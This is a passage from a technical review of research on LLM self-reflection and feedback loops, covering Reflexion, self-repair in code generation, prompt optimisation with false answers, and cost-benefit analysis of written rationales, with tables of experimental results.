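The prompt with the false instruction came from a search that tested several versions in each round. This validation could help by stopping a bad revision from replacing a good prompt, or by giving the search more chances to find an exceptionally good one. To tell these effects apart, Melcer and colleagues ran 40 more trials on Web of Lies without validation, and 15 with validation at each setting from one to five new prompts per round.

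Writing and testing a single new prompt each round protects against bad revisions but offers no extra choice, and it brought no significant improvement (p = 0.44). With five new prompts to choose from, accuracy was significantly higher (p = 0.0014). Accuracy tended to rise with the number of prompts, though the correlation was weak. In this setting, most of the benefit seems to come from having more prompts to choose from, which fits the good results of Chen's loop. However, 15 trials may be too few to detect a small benefit from avoiding bad revisions.

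*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) applies a similar idea to GEPA. Its variants try more revisions at once but run 20 full validations instead of 30. In seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, one of these variants performed best.

Correct answers may also matter more for choosing among prompts than for writing them. In an exploratory test, Melcer and colleagues falsified both the training and validation answers in some searches. This significantly lowered accuracy in one of six comparisons, on arithmetic with the three-request procedure (p = 0.024). The evidence is thin, with only five trials per condition, but there is good reason to expect such a difference, because an optimiser can still give sensible advice after reading a false answer, whereas false validation answers can make the search reject its best prompt.

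### Wrong diagnoses

Researchers already had doubts about the optimiser's diagnoses with the earlier models. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to improve prompts for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat on four reasoning and language tasks. In one experiment, they altered Llama's answers to the training questions and had GPT-4 explain these made-up errors instead of the real ones. The results were similar to those with real errors on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, object counting.

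Ma and colleagues then sorted the feedback on the counting task by topic, and the topics were much the same for real and made-up errors and for both target models. GPT-4's feedback often said that the target model might not count "a" or "an" as one, and this point kept appearing even when the prompt already covered it. From the second step on, more than half of the feedback on each prompt repeated a point from earlier feedback on that prompt. They concluded that GPT-4's feedback was probably made up of guesses at likely causes, based on its prior knowledge of the task.

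The feedback still had some value. When they took the prompts from the first or second round of feedback and searched only for better wordings, the results on most tasks beat those of the same search starting from the original prompts. Some of the advice must therefore have been good, but GPT-4 often didn't express it in the best way when writing the new prompt. The target models were also poor at following new instructions, which made even correct advice less useful. Current models are much better at this, so these results matter mainly as an early example of feedback that helps without identifying the real error.

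Telling the optimiser which questions its last edit fixed and which it broke might reduce repetition. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compared five GPT-4o-mini runs that included this report with five that didn't. An average of 3.1 training examples changed between right and wrong in each round with the report, and 5.2 without it. The edits became less disruptive, but the experiment doesn't show that they became more accurate.

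A wrong diagnosis does most harm when none of the proposed revisions address the real fault, because an evaluator can reject bad revisions but can't supply the right one. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. The prompt made the model give its final answer before its working, so the working couldn't help it reach the answer. The reflections recommended clearer steps and more careful arithmetic, but never putting the working first.

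Liu and colleagues' own system, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same starting point. It has a model propose several labelled hypotheses about the fault, then tests the resulting prompts side by side. It also occasionally restarts at random, which might rescue a search from a bad starting prompt without a correct diagnosis. The recovery therefore doesn't show how much the hypotheses contributed.

*ESPO* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Only methods that used reflection recovered a good prompt from deliberately weak starting prompts, which averaged 31.12% over seven datasets. GEPA reached 70.91% and ESPO, a newer reflective method, 74.67%, while COPRO, which doesn't use reflection, reached 50.93%. The kind of fault may explain the difference. One of ESPO's weak prompts included an instruction to lean towards "negative" when judging the tone of tweets. Both the instruction and the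 resulting errors, all in the same direction, were visible to the optimiser. The order of two output fields is easier to overlook, and a wrong sum looks much like an ordinary arithmetic slip.

Researchers can measure the accuracy of diagnoses directly by planting a known fault. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a system for improving the code and instructions around an AI agent, tested the system's diagnoses on 1,354 records of runs, each with one planted fault. The model's first guess at the type of fault was right 62.0% of the time, and its list of possibilities almost always included the right one. But it identified the exact step that had gone wrong only 36.9% of the time. These diagnoses may be good enough for advice about general habits, which needs only the type of fault, but repairing a particular step also requires knowing its location.

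Some wrong diagnoses come from the wording of the prompt. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a loop that translates written rules into formal logic in several steps and repairs its mistakes. On two sets of rules, a GPT model attributed the error to the first step in 83% and 97% of rounds, regardless of where the error was. Its instructions were to check the steps in order and stop at the first failure. With a new prompt to consider all the steps together, it chose the first step in only 9% and 16% of cases. In a separate test, Claude diagnosed the errors while the GPT model still wrote every repair, and the repaired translations matched the original rules more often on both sets.

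## Diagnosing a failed attempt, and what a wrong diagnosis does

General advice can improve a prompt even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. But when an agent retries a task it failed, it meets the same obstacle every time, so a correct diagnosis could help it directly and a wrong one could repeatedly mislead it.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion, the system that Shinn and colleagues built, is the best-known design for such an agent. A round goes like this:

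1. A model, the actor, attempts the task, and the loop records its actions and the environment's responses.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. Depending on the task, it compares the answer with the right one, applies a fixed rule, asks a model or runs tests.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record, the result and any earlier notes, and writes down what went wrong and what to do instead.
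4. The loop stores this reflection and drops the oldest one if the memory is full.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

The model's weights never change, so the agent learns only through these notes.

In one example, the task was to examine a mug with the desk lamp. The agent found a mug on desk 1, next to a lamp, and picked it up. It then walked to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. Both attempts returned "Nothing happens." In its reflection, the agent wrote, "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to start there. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

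The diagnosis was wrong, although Shinn and colleagues present it as the agent recognising its mistake. The agent picked up the mug first both times, so the order didn't matter. Its mistake was to walk away from the lamp. The reflection still helped, because it recorded where the lamp was.

This task comes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. With GPT-3 as the actor, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. The comparison agent could also retry after each failure, but without notes, and it stopped improving after six or seven attempts, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

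For programming tasks, the model writes its own unit tests, and the loop runs them. Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections in turn, using GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust problems.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 30 |
| Reflections without tests | 26 |
| Tests without reflections | 30 |
| Tests and reflections | 34 |

Reflections without tests made results worse, apparently because the model couldn't tell which programs already worked and kept editing them. Adding reflections to tests solved four more problems, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Tests that the model writes itself can also mislead the search. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77%, compared with 80% for a single attempt.

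Reflexion also failed on WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful.

### Explanations from someone else

If bad diagnoses hold these loops back, better ones should lead to more repairs. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using one model to explain a failure and another to repair the program. The explaining model saw the program and either its error message or an input for which the program gave the wrong output.

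When the same model explained the failure and repaired the program, repair was often barely better than writing new programs. With GPT-4, ten initial programs with one repair each had a pass rate 5% higher than the same number of fresh attempts, while two initial programs with ten repairs each had a pass rate 3% lower. But whenever a stronger model wrote the explanations, the weaker model did better than with its own explanations or with fresh attempts. Code Llama, for example, improved with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

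Olausson and colleagues then recruited 16 programmers to explain 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. Each program had two explanations from people and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs with each explanation. The table gives the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | Programmers' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
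| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The programmers' explanations raised the success rate by a factor of 1.58. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers expressed uncertainty in 7 explanations and GPT-4 in none.

Inaccurate explanations alone could account for most of the gap. If they never led to a successful repair, accurate explanations must have succeeded 56% of the time when GPT-4 wrote them and 58% when programmers did. But if GPT-4 ignored the inaccurate explanations and repaired the program anyway 20% of the time, those figures fall to 42% and 56%, and the programmers' accurate explanations must also have been more useful. The programmers did suggest large changes to a program's approach slightly more often than GPT-4 did.

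These models are old, and current ones diagnose programs far better, but a useful diagnosis can still come from a model or person other than the program's author. The programmers' explanations helped because they were correct about the program, even though the programmers had no access to the computation that produced GPT-4's mistakes. A loop can therefore take its diagnoses from whichever model or person gives the best ones, and a model's explanation of its own failure deserves no extra trust for coming from that model.

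### The right place and the wrong cause

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models diagnose failures correctly, using 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, from text adventures to shopping. Two models annotated the main failures in each record, and a human expert settled their disagreements. The tested models had to say whether each attempt had gone wrong, at which steps, and why. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, noticed a problem in about 94% of the records, but each got all three answers right in fewer than 30%.

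The researchers also tested whether a correct diagnosis helps later. An agent first read a record containing one kind of failure, sometimes followed by unrelated records. It then took over another attempt just before the point where the same kind of failure had occurred. The table covers mistakes at a single step, such as ignoring a clear warning. The middle row is calculated from the published figures for the other groups.

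| What the model got right about the earlier failure | How often the agent avoided the failure later |
|---|---|
| Steps and cause | 48.5% |
| Steps but not cause | 21% |
| Not the steps | 39.6% |

Agents avoided the failure most often when the model had diagnosed it fully. They did worse when the model had found the right steps but the wrong cause than when it hadn't found the steps. A possible explanation is that an agent that knows which action failed but misunderstands why may change something irrelevant and fail again, whereas a diagnosis of some other moment may not affect its behaviour at the critical step.

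But this is a correlation, and the mix of tasks could explain part of it. With Qwen3-32B, a Reflexion agent avoided repeating its earlier failure 16% of the time in household tasks and 58% of the time in science experiments. If a model is better at locating failures in tasks where agents rarely avoid repeating them, locating failures will look harmful even if it isn't. The diagnoses were also answers to separate test questions, and an agent may write something different in its own notes. For questions about the cause, the model was given the right steps.

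Huang and colleagues found that Reflexion's notes had little effect in this test. The Reflexion agent avoided the earlier failure 36.7% of the time on average across the six tasks, compared with 35.4% for an agent with no memory. Other kinds of memory did better on some tasks. Lessons could also do harm outside their original setting. In text adventures, agents that had just read a record from a different subtask scored lower than the agent with no memory.

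### Memories about the wrong object

A loop that stores wrong diagnoses may keep acting on them. In the ten-fault example, a wrong diagnosis wasted only one attempt, because the loop moved on after the repair failed. Reflexion puts the diagnosis in the next prompt, where it can influence both the next attempt and the next reflection.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this pattern in old logs of Reflexion running with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. Of the 134 tasks, 50 had needed at least one reflection. In 16 of these, at least half of the reflections after the first nearly copied an earlier one. None of the 121 reflections named the object the agent was supposed to handle. One task was to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine, and all 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave.

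They ran the 16 tasks again under several conditions, with up to ten attempts each:

| Condition | Reflections that named the right object | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, memory wiped before each attempt | – | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, failures extracted by a program | 86% | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 100% | 2 |

In the second condition, a short program listed the actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and those the agent kept repeating. GPT-3.5 then explained these failures and wrote a new plan. The prompt also stated the task and asked for the exact objects by name, which could explain most of the rise to 86%. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but still solved only two tasks. It sometimes copied parts of its plans into the game as commands, which the game couldn't interpret.

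Dixit and colleagues treat the two tasks solved without memory as evidence that the stored reflections had caused failures. The agent solved both on its first attempt, while the original runs had needed seven and eight attempts. But Reflexion's memory is always empty on the first attempt, so the original agent had failed under the same condition. The new run's immediate success must be due to chance or some other change in the setup. The old reflections may have prolonged the failures after the first attempt, but two tasks are weak evidence for that.

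The other 14 tasks are also hard to interpret. Dixit and colleagues conclude that these were beyond the agent's abilities, since it failed them even without memory. They also write that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but their table lists how many attempts it took to solve each task, and 12 of the 16 took ten or fewer. The numbers range from 2 to 14 and add up to 121, the number of reflections. Since the agent writes a reflection after every failure, it presumably solved a task with only two reflections soon after the second one. If so, the original agent solved many tasks that the agent without memory couldn't, despite reflections about the wrong objects.

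That would be surprising, because an agent looking for a tomato shouldn't succeed at a task about a mug. An error in matching the logs to the tasks could explain it, and would also explain why none of the 121 reflections named the right object. Dixit and colleagues don't describe a check that would rule this out.

### Do pass-or-fail signals invite invented causes?

Dixit and colleagues argue that the feedback is to blame, because an agent that knows only that it failed has to guess why, and the guess goes into memory as fact. They support this with a comparison across tasks. With pass-or-fail feedback, the share with stuck memories was 32% for household tasks, 82% for shopping and 46% for questions that need several documents. It was 17% for programming, where unit tests show what failed.

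The argument is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the tasks differ in much more than their feedback. The figures also measure different things, since the 46% is the share of questions the agent never answered correctly, while the others count repetitive memories.

Coarse feedback can't explain the wrong objects, because the record included the task description and the model didn't have to guess the object. GPT-4o-mini had the same feedback and never got the object wrong, which suggests that the errors came from GPT-3.5 itself. Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Olausson and colleagues gave GPT-4 error messages and failing inputs, and 40% of its explanations were still inaccurate.

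Checking whether a diagnosis names the object is also a crude test. In the mug example, the right diagnosis would have been "I should have gone back to desk 1 before using the lamp", which doesn't mention the mug. The reflection that Reflexion produced mentions the mug four times and gives the wrong cause. The test can show that a model has lost track of its task, but it is weak evidence of whether the model understands why it failed.

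Wang's experiment with REFLEX gives better evidence that wrong diagnoses do harm. When the critic received a picture of another program's behaviour, the search took longer than it did with no critic.

### Repeating the same mistake

Even when a model can identify the rule it broke, it may break it again. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models of that time, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to produce trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to avoid copying questions from published tests, and three of the eight also judged the results.

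When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and wrote a new question. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. But when the new question also failed, it failed for the same kind of reason 85.4% of the time. Chance alone would have produced a match 74.7% of the time, because some kinds of failure were much more common than others. The explanations and advice evidently didn't steer the models away from their original mistakes.

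In one case, o4-mini chose a published riddle about lily pads and wrote that the riddle wasn't in the published tests. It repeated both the choice and the claim on the next attempt. It already accounted for the rule against copying but was wrong about which riddles the rule excluded, so a reminder of the rule couldn't help.

Much of the improvement probably came from trying again. A plain request to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Full explanations did somewhat better, although the advantage wasn't significant for six of the eight models.

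The benefit also depended on the task. When models had to invent questions, 17% passed on the first try, and only about 13% of those that failed passed after another try. When models could adapt existing puzzles, 29% passed on the first try, and 44% of those that failed passed after another.

### Testing a suspected cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can reliably identify the cause of a failure by reading the record of it, because the record also contains many things that merely happened before the failure. They recommend restoring the situation partway through, changing only the suspected cause and letting the agent continue. In the mug example, the second attempt happened to be a rough test of this kind. The agent again picked up the mug before using the lamp, but this time it stayed at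 desk 1 and succeeded, so the order wasn't the problem.

Restoring the situation can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies looked identical, but at the higher failure rate they continued differently from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the saved state didn't include the position in the random number sequence. After they added it, every copy behaved like the original.

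Rerunning a program is easier, and *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that relies on it. The tasks require exact measurements of an image, such as how many pixels a photograph has been shifted by. A model writes a Python program to compute the answer. After failures, the model updates a small collection of written procedures, called skills, which go into later prompts.

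The model first reflects by reading the failed programs and their output. If several rounds bring no improvement, it switches to what Yang and colleagues call executable reflection, in which it can rerun the failed code for up to ten steps, print intermediate values and test possible repairs against the correct answers. It changes a skill only after confirming the cause on several failed examples. The loop uses the finished skills only if they raise accuracy by at least three points on separate validation images.

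Some faults are almost impossible to find by reading a program's final output. Image data often consists of whole numbers from 0 to 255, and in that format 10 minus 20 gives 246 instead of −10. The program doesn't crash, and the output may look reasonable. Printing the result of the subtraction reveals the problem.

Yang and colleagues also ran the search with more rounds of reading instead of executable reflection. They ran each version three times on each of 30 tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the average gain in validation accuracy, in percentage points, over the same model without skills.

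| Type of task | With executable reflection | Reading only |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how an image was changed | 20.2 | 7.3 |
| Finding exact positions | 32.7 | 28.9 |
| Measuring colours | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Detecting and counting faint patterns | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| All tasks | 19.7 | 13.8 |

Removing executable reflection took away 6.0 of the 19.7 points. Most of the loss was on tasks that involve working out how an image was changed, where errors are often hidden in intermediate values. Reading worked slightly better for faint patterns, perhaps because the experiments replaced more useful rounds of reading. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost 3.0 of its 12.2 points without executable reflection.

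Some of this gain may come from extra computation and search rather than from better diagnoses. An executable session can take ten steps and try repairs until one gives the right answers, while reading takes one model call. But a repair that works on several failed examples is better evidence about the fault than an explanation that merely sounds right.

The skills also helped models that hadn't written them. Skills from the 27B model raised the 9B model's accuracy from 11.1% to 34.5%, while the 9B model's own skills raised it to 30.6%. GPT-5.6-luna was the most accurate model in the study, but its skills raised the 9B model's accuracy to only 17.9%. Yang and colleagues suggest that these skills required more reliable coding than the 9B model could manage.

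*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) also measured how well a model diagnoses agents' failures, using 62 failed attempts at office tasks such as issuing refunds. The attempts averaged 66 steps. The diagnosing model read the whole record of an attempt and chose one action to replace. The researchers restored the environment to that point, replaced the action and let the original agent continue five times. They also let it continue five times from its original action and subtracted that success rate from the first, to exclude recoveries that would have happened anyway.

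The highest-scoring of 13 recent models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired. The diagnosing models knew that the attempt had failed but not why, so a capable model with a full record of the attempt can make a useful diagnosis from a pass-or-fail signal. However, the score measures whether the replacement worked, and a model can make up for a mistake with a good replacement without identifying the mistake.

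A cause that explains one failure may not explain the next. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by building new tasks that kept the suspected trigger of a failure but changed details such as the subject or file format. For example, if an agent seemed to have failed because it stopped before saving a required report, the new tasks also required a saved file. The same agent then attempted the new tasks, and a model judged whether it repeated the mistake.

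Of the 119 explanations tested, 48 described a mistake that never recurred, and only 20 described one that was tested on at least three new tasks and recurred in at least two thirds of them. The rest recurred less often or had too few tests. When a mistake doesn't recur, it may have had a different cause, or the explanation may be right but depend on some detail of the original task. Recurrence doesn't prove an explanation right either, because there were no matching tasks without the supposed trigger. Still, an explanation that fails this test is a poor lesson to store for other tasks, even if it would help the agent retry the original one.

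## Separating the explanation's effect from that of extra computation

Extra computation may explain part of the advantage of executable reflection and of most other loops with rationales. Choosing a different comparison can even reverse a result.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave a code model with 1.5 billion parameters up to eight retries on Python tasks it had failed. The model solved 56.6% of the 378 tasks on a single attempt. Retrying raised this to 74.9% when each retry prompt contained only the original task, but to only 68.8% when the prompt included the failed program and the test output. The 12.2-point gain from retrying with feedback is therefore not evidence that the feedback helped.

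### A break-even rule

Suppose that a proposal costs c to write and e to evaluate, and that it improves on the best candidate so far with probability p. The loop then needs 1/p proposals per improvement on average, at a total cost of (c + e)/p. A rationale that costs r and raises the probability to p′ changes this to (c + r + e)/p′. The rationale pays if the second figure is lower, which is the same as

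```
p' / (c + r + e)  >  p / (c + e)
```

Suppose a proposal takes 1,000 tokens, a rationale takes 600, and the chance of improvement without the rationale is 2%. If evaluation counts as zero tokens, the rationale makes each round 60% longer, so p′, the chance of improvement with the rationale, has to exceed 3.2%. If an evaluation counts as 10,000 tokens, the rationale adds only 5.5% to the round, and p′ has to exceed about 2.1%. Rationales are therefore easiest to justify when the evaluator is a slow simulator or a laboratory experiment, and hardest when it is a unit test that runs in milliseconds.

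A low threshold is also hard to check. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3.2% at the 5% significance level requires about 2,800 proposals with rationales and as many without. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% requires more than 250,000 of each.

Even when a model has a rationale for its edits, they can work no better than random ones. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a language model that used feedback from a small number of costly labels to edit a prediction model and choose what to measure next. Across 36 assays, the resulting rankings were no better than those from random edits, and repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation.

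The rule leaves out some of the computation and time used. A model has to reread a stored rationale each time a later prompt includes it, and reading can take more computation than writing. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a verifier that checks solutions step by step. One run takes as much computation as 8.5 fresh solutions if only the text it writes is counted, and as much as 19 if the text it reads is also counted. Reflection can also take longer because each reflection has to wait for the result it comments on, while fresh attempts can run in parallel.

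### Self-criticism without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes correction with outside feedback from *intrinsic self-correction*, where a model reviews its answer with no outside information about whether it is right. Some well-known gains, including Reflexion's, came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The table gives accuracy after up to two rounds of review, with and without the correct answer being used this way.

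| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, stops once the answer is right | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5, no outside help | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, stops once the answer is right | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, no outside help | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

If the loop revises only wrong answers, accuracy can't fall, and even random guessing raises it. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, two random guesses among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9% and GPT-4's to 91.0%. Self-criticism did slightly better than this for GPT-3.5 and worse for GPT-4. A generate-and-test loop can legitimately use knowledge of which answers are wrong, because it has an evaluator, but the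 gain from stopping at the right moment comes from the evaluator.

Huang and colleagues found another confound in *Self-Refine*, a 2023 method in which a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. On a task of writing text containing a given set of words, the original study reported that self-criticism raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. But the prompt asking for criticism contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-criticism lowered this to 75.1.

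These models are old, and neither experiment tested other uses of the same computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods with the simplest use of extra tokens, which is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. It counted every token a method generated, including critiques, and gave repeated sampling the same number. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, tested on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

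No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of 36 comparisons. Three of the methods have the model inspect its own output: Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism, a version of Reflexion that always reflects three times, and a procedure in which the model writes eight solutions and picks the best. These three did worse than repeated sampling in all 18 of their comparisons. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with an asterisk where the loss was statistically reliable.

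| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Reflexion, forced | Pick the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 |

The ten asterisks mark differences that are significant after correcting for the number of methods tested within each row. Only two losses remain significant after correcting across all 36 comparisons, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any single cell.

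In five of the six settings, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single step-by-step answer, to the first decimal place, so its losses don't mean that criticism made the answers worse. Its three rounds of criticism and rewriting used about five or six times as many tokens as the single answer, and using those tokens for repeated sampling instead would have raised accuracy.

To test the method in which the model picks the best of eight solutions, Mirzaei took the same eight solutions and used their most common answer instead. The most common answer was right more often in all six settings. The margin was 5.3 to 17.3 points for the two smaller models but only 2.0 and 1.3 points for the 7B model, too small to distinguish from zero. The 7B model mostly closed the gap by choosing the most common answer more often. When it chose a different answer and exactly one of the two was right, the model's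 choice was right at most a third of the time.

In its published form, Reflexion retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so every run consisted of one attempt and a self-check, with no reflections. Reflexion still scored 3.9 points higher on GSM8K than a baseline that used the same amount of computation, though the difference wasn't significant. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy could have reported this as mild support for reflection.

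None of Mirzaei's methods had access to the right answer, so his experiment tests loops without an outside evaluator. An evaluator could have rejected the bad rewrites and signaled to Reflexion that its answers were wrong. The models are also small, and in mathematics a critique can change only one final answer. Essays and drawings have no most common answer to select, so self-criticism would be compared with a weaker alternative.

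### When the loop does return results

*WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) tests models on a game in which they have 100 guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, the model learns how close the guess ranks to the secret word in similarity of meaning. On 50 puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini found 62% of the words, but 48% when the prompt required it to explain each guess before making it.

That is a difference of seven puzzles. The 95% interval for the 62% figure alone runs from 48% to 74%, so chance could explain the drop. McDonald and Emami suggest that the explanations duplicated reasoning that o4-mini already does before it answers. The standard prompt told models to reply with only a single word, so requiring an explanation also changed the reply format. Later prompts listed only earlier guesses and their ranks, so the test seems to measure the effect of writing explanations and provides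 little evidence about the effect of reading them in later rounds.

Verma's experiment tests both the evaluator's feedback and a written diagnosis. The table shows the share of tasks solved after up to eight retries, with output tokens used in brackets.

| What the retry prompt added to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
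| The failed program and its test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

Tests like these take almost no compute to run, so the break-even rule is at its strictest, and the written diagnosis never came close to meeting it. Its best result, at 7B parameters, was an insignificant gain of 0.8 points over plain retrying, and it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

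Much of the trouble seems to come from the failed program rather than the feedback about it. When the models could see their failed program, they produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they couldn't. Across six configurations from two model families, Verma found that the penalty was smaller where the models' first attempts were better. It may therefore be small or absent for the strongest current models, which he didn't test.

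Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this pull directly in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model had to call a software tool, such as a calendar. Adding a failed call and its error message to the prompt raised that call's probability, among four possible next calls, from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out which part of the record caused the effect, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. Most of the effect remained, and padding the neutral message to the length of the error made little difference. On the two models tested, the real record had added roughly 19 units of log-probability. Replacing it with a placebo record, which showed a different wrong call with its own genuine error, removed about 14 of those units. Replacing it with a bare note that an attempt had failed, with neither call nor diagnosis, removed almost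 all of them.

A loop that shows a failed candidate with a rationale may do worse than one that shows neither, even if the rationale is good. An experiment on rationales therefore has to show the same candidate in every condition.

In Gumaan's tests, removing the record altogether didn't stop the agent from repeating failed actions. When the agent always chose the most likely words, deleting the failed attempt restored the prompt that had caused it, and the agent made the same call again. On 24 tasks, 80% of its failed actions repeated an earlier one, compared with 31% under the ordinary record. A control without feedback therefore needs some randomness in how the model writes, so that retries don't all repeat the first attempt.

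### Four controls

Four control conditions would show what a rationale's content contributes. Suppose the real rationale is the one from the packing example, "Best fit put the 50 where it left 10 units that nothing could use."

| Control | Example | What the real rationale's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | The rule and its score | Whether the rationale is worth having at all |
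| Irrelevant text of equal length | A sentence about the history of shipping | The value of saying something relevant, apart from the effect of more text |
| A rationale from another candidate | "This rule opens a new bin for every small item" | The value of information about this particular candidate |
| A deliberately wrong rationale | "Best fit failed because it placed the 90 too early" | The value of being correct |

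An experiment should include two controls without rationales. One gets the same number of attempts, to test whether the rationale improves a proposal. The other gets the same total compute, and so more attempts, which tests whether the loop should use rationales. Weindel and Heckel made roughly the second comparison for design descriptions by fixing the token budget, and the search did worse with descriptions than without them.

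Comparing the controls with one another also helps explain a gain. If irrelevant text beats no text with the same number of attempts, the model benefits from extra processing or from a varied prompt. If another candidate's rationale works as well as the real one, the benefit comes from general advice about the task. A wrong rationale that does worse than none shows that the model follows what it reads. If the wrong rationale does as well as the correct one, this suggests that the model ignores the stated cause or benefits from something both versions share. When Melcer and colleagues gave prompt optimisers false answers, these mostly did as well as the correct ones.

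A rationale swapped in from another candidate may happen to be right for this one, because many candidates fail in the same way. If the model writes its rationale just before the code, swapping the rationale afterwards can't affect that code, so the experimenter has to insert the replacement into the unfinished reply and let the model continue.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) comes closest to the full set. The task was to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the evaluator was exact. Qwen3.6-27B had already failed each of 167 hard problems once. It then made four new, independent attempts at each problem under each condition, with its separate reasoning mode off.

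| What the prompt added to the theorem and an instruction to prove it | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 |
| Random words, in five versions | 42 to 49 |
| A notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 33 |
| The notice and a reflection by the model | 42 |
| The notice and the failed attempt's error message | 41 |
| The notice and another problem's error message | 39 |
| The notice and the failed proof | 18 |
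| The notice, the failed proof and its error message | 40 |
| The notice, the failed proof and another problem's error message | 26 |

The reflection did no better than random words. When shown with the failed proof, the correct error message did clearly better than one from another problem, so its content mattered there. But showing the failed proof hurt performance, and the correct message only made up for that loss, so the model did no better than with a fresh attempt. Without the failed proof, the two error messages gave nearly the same result.

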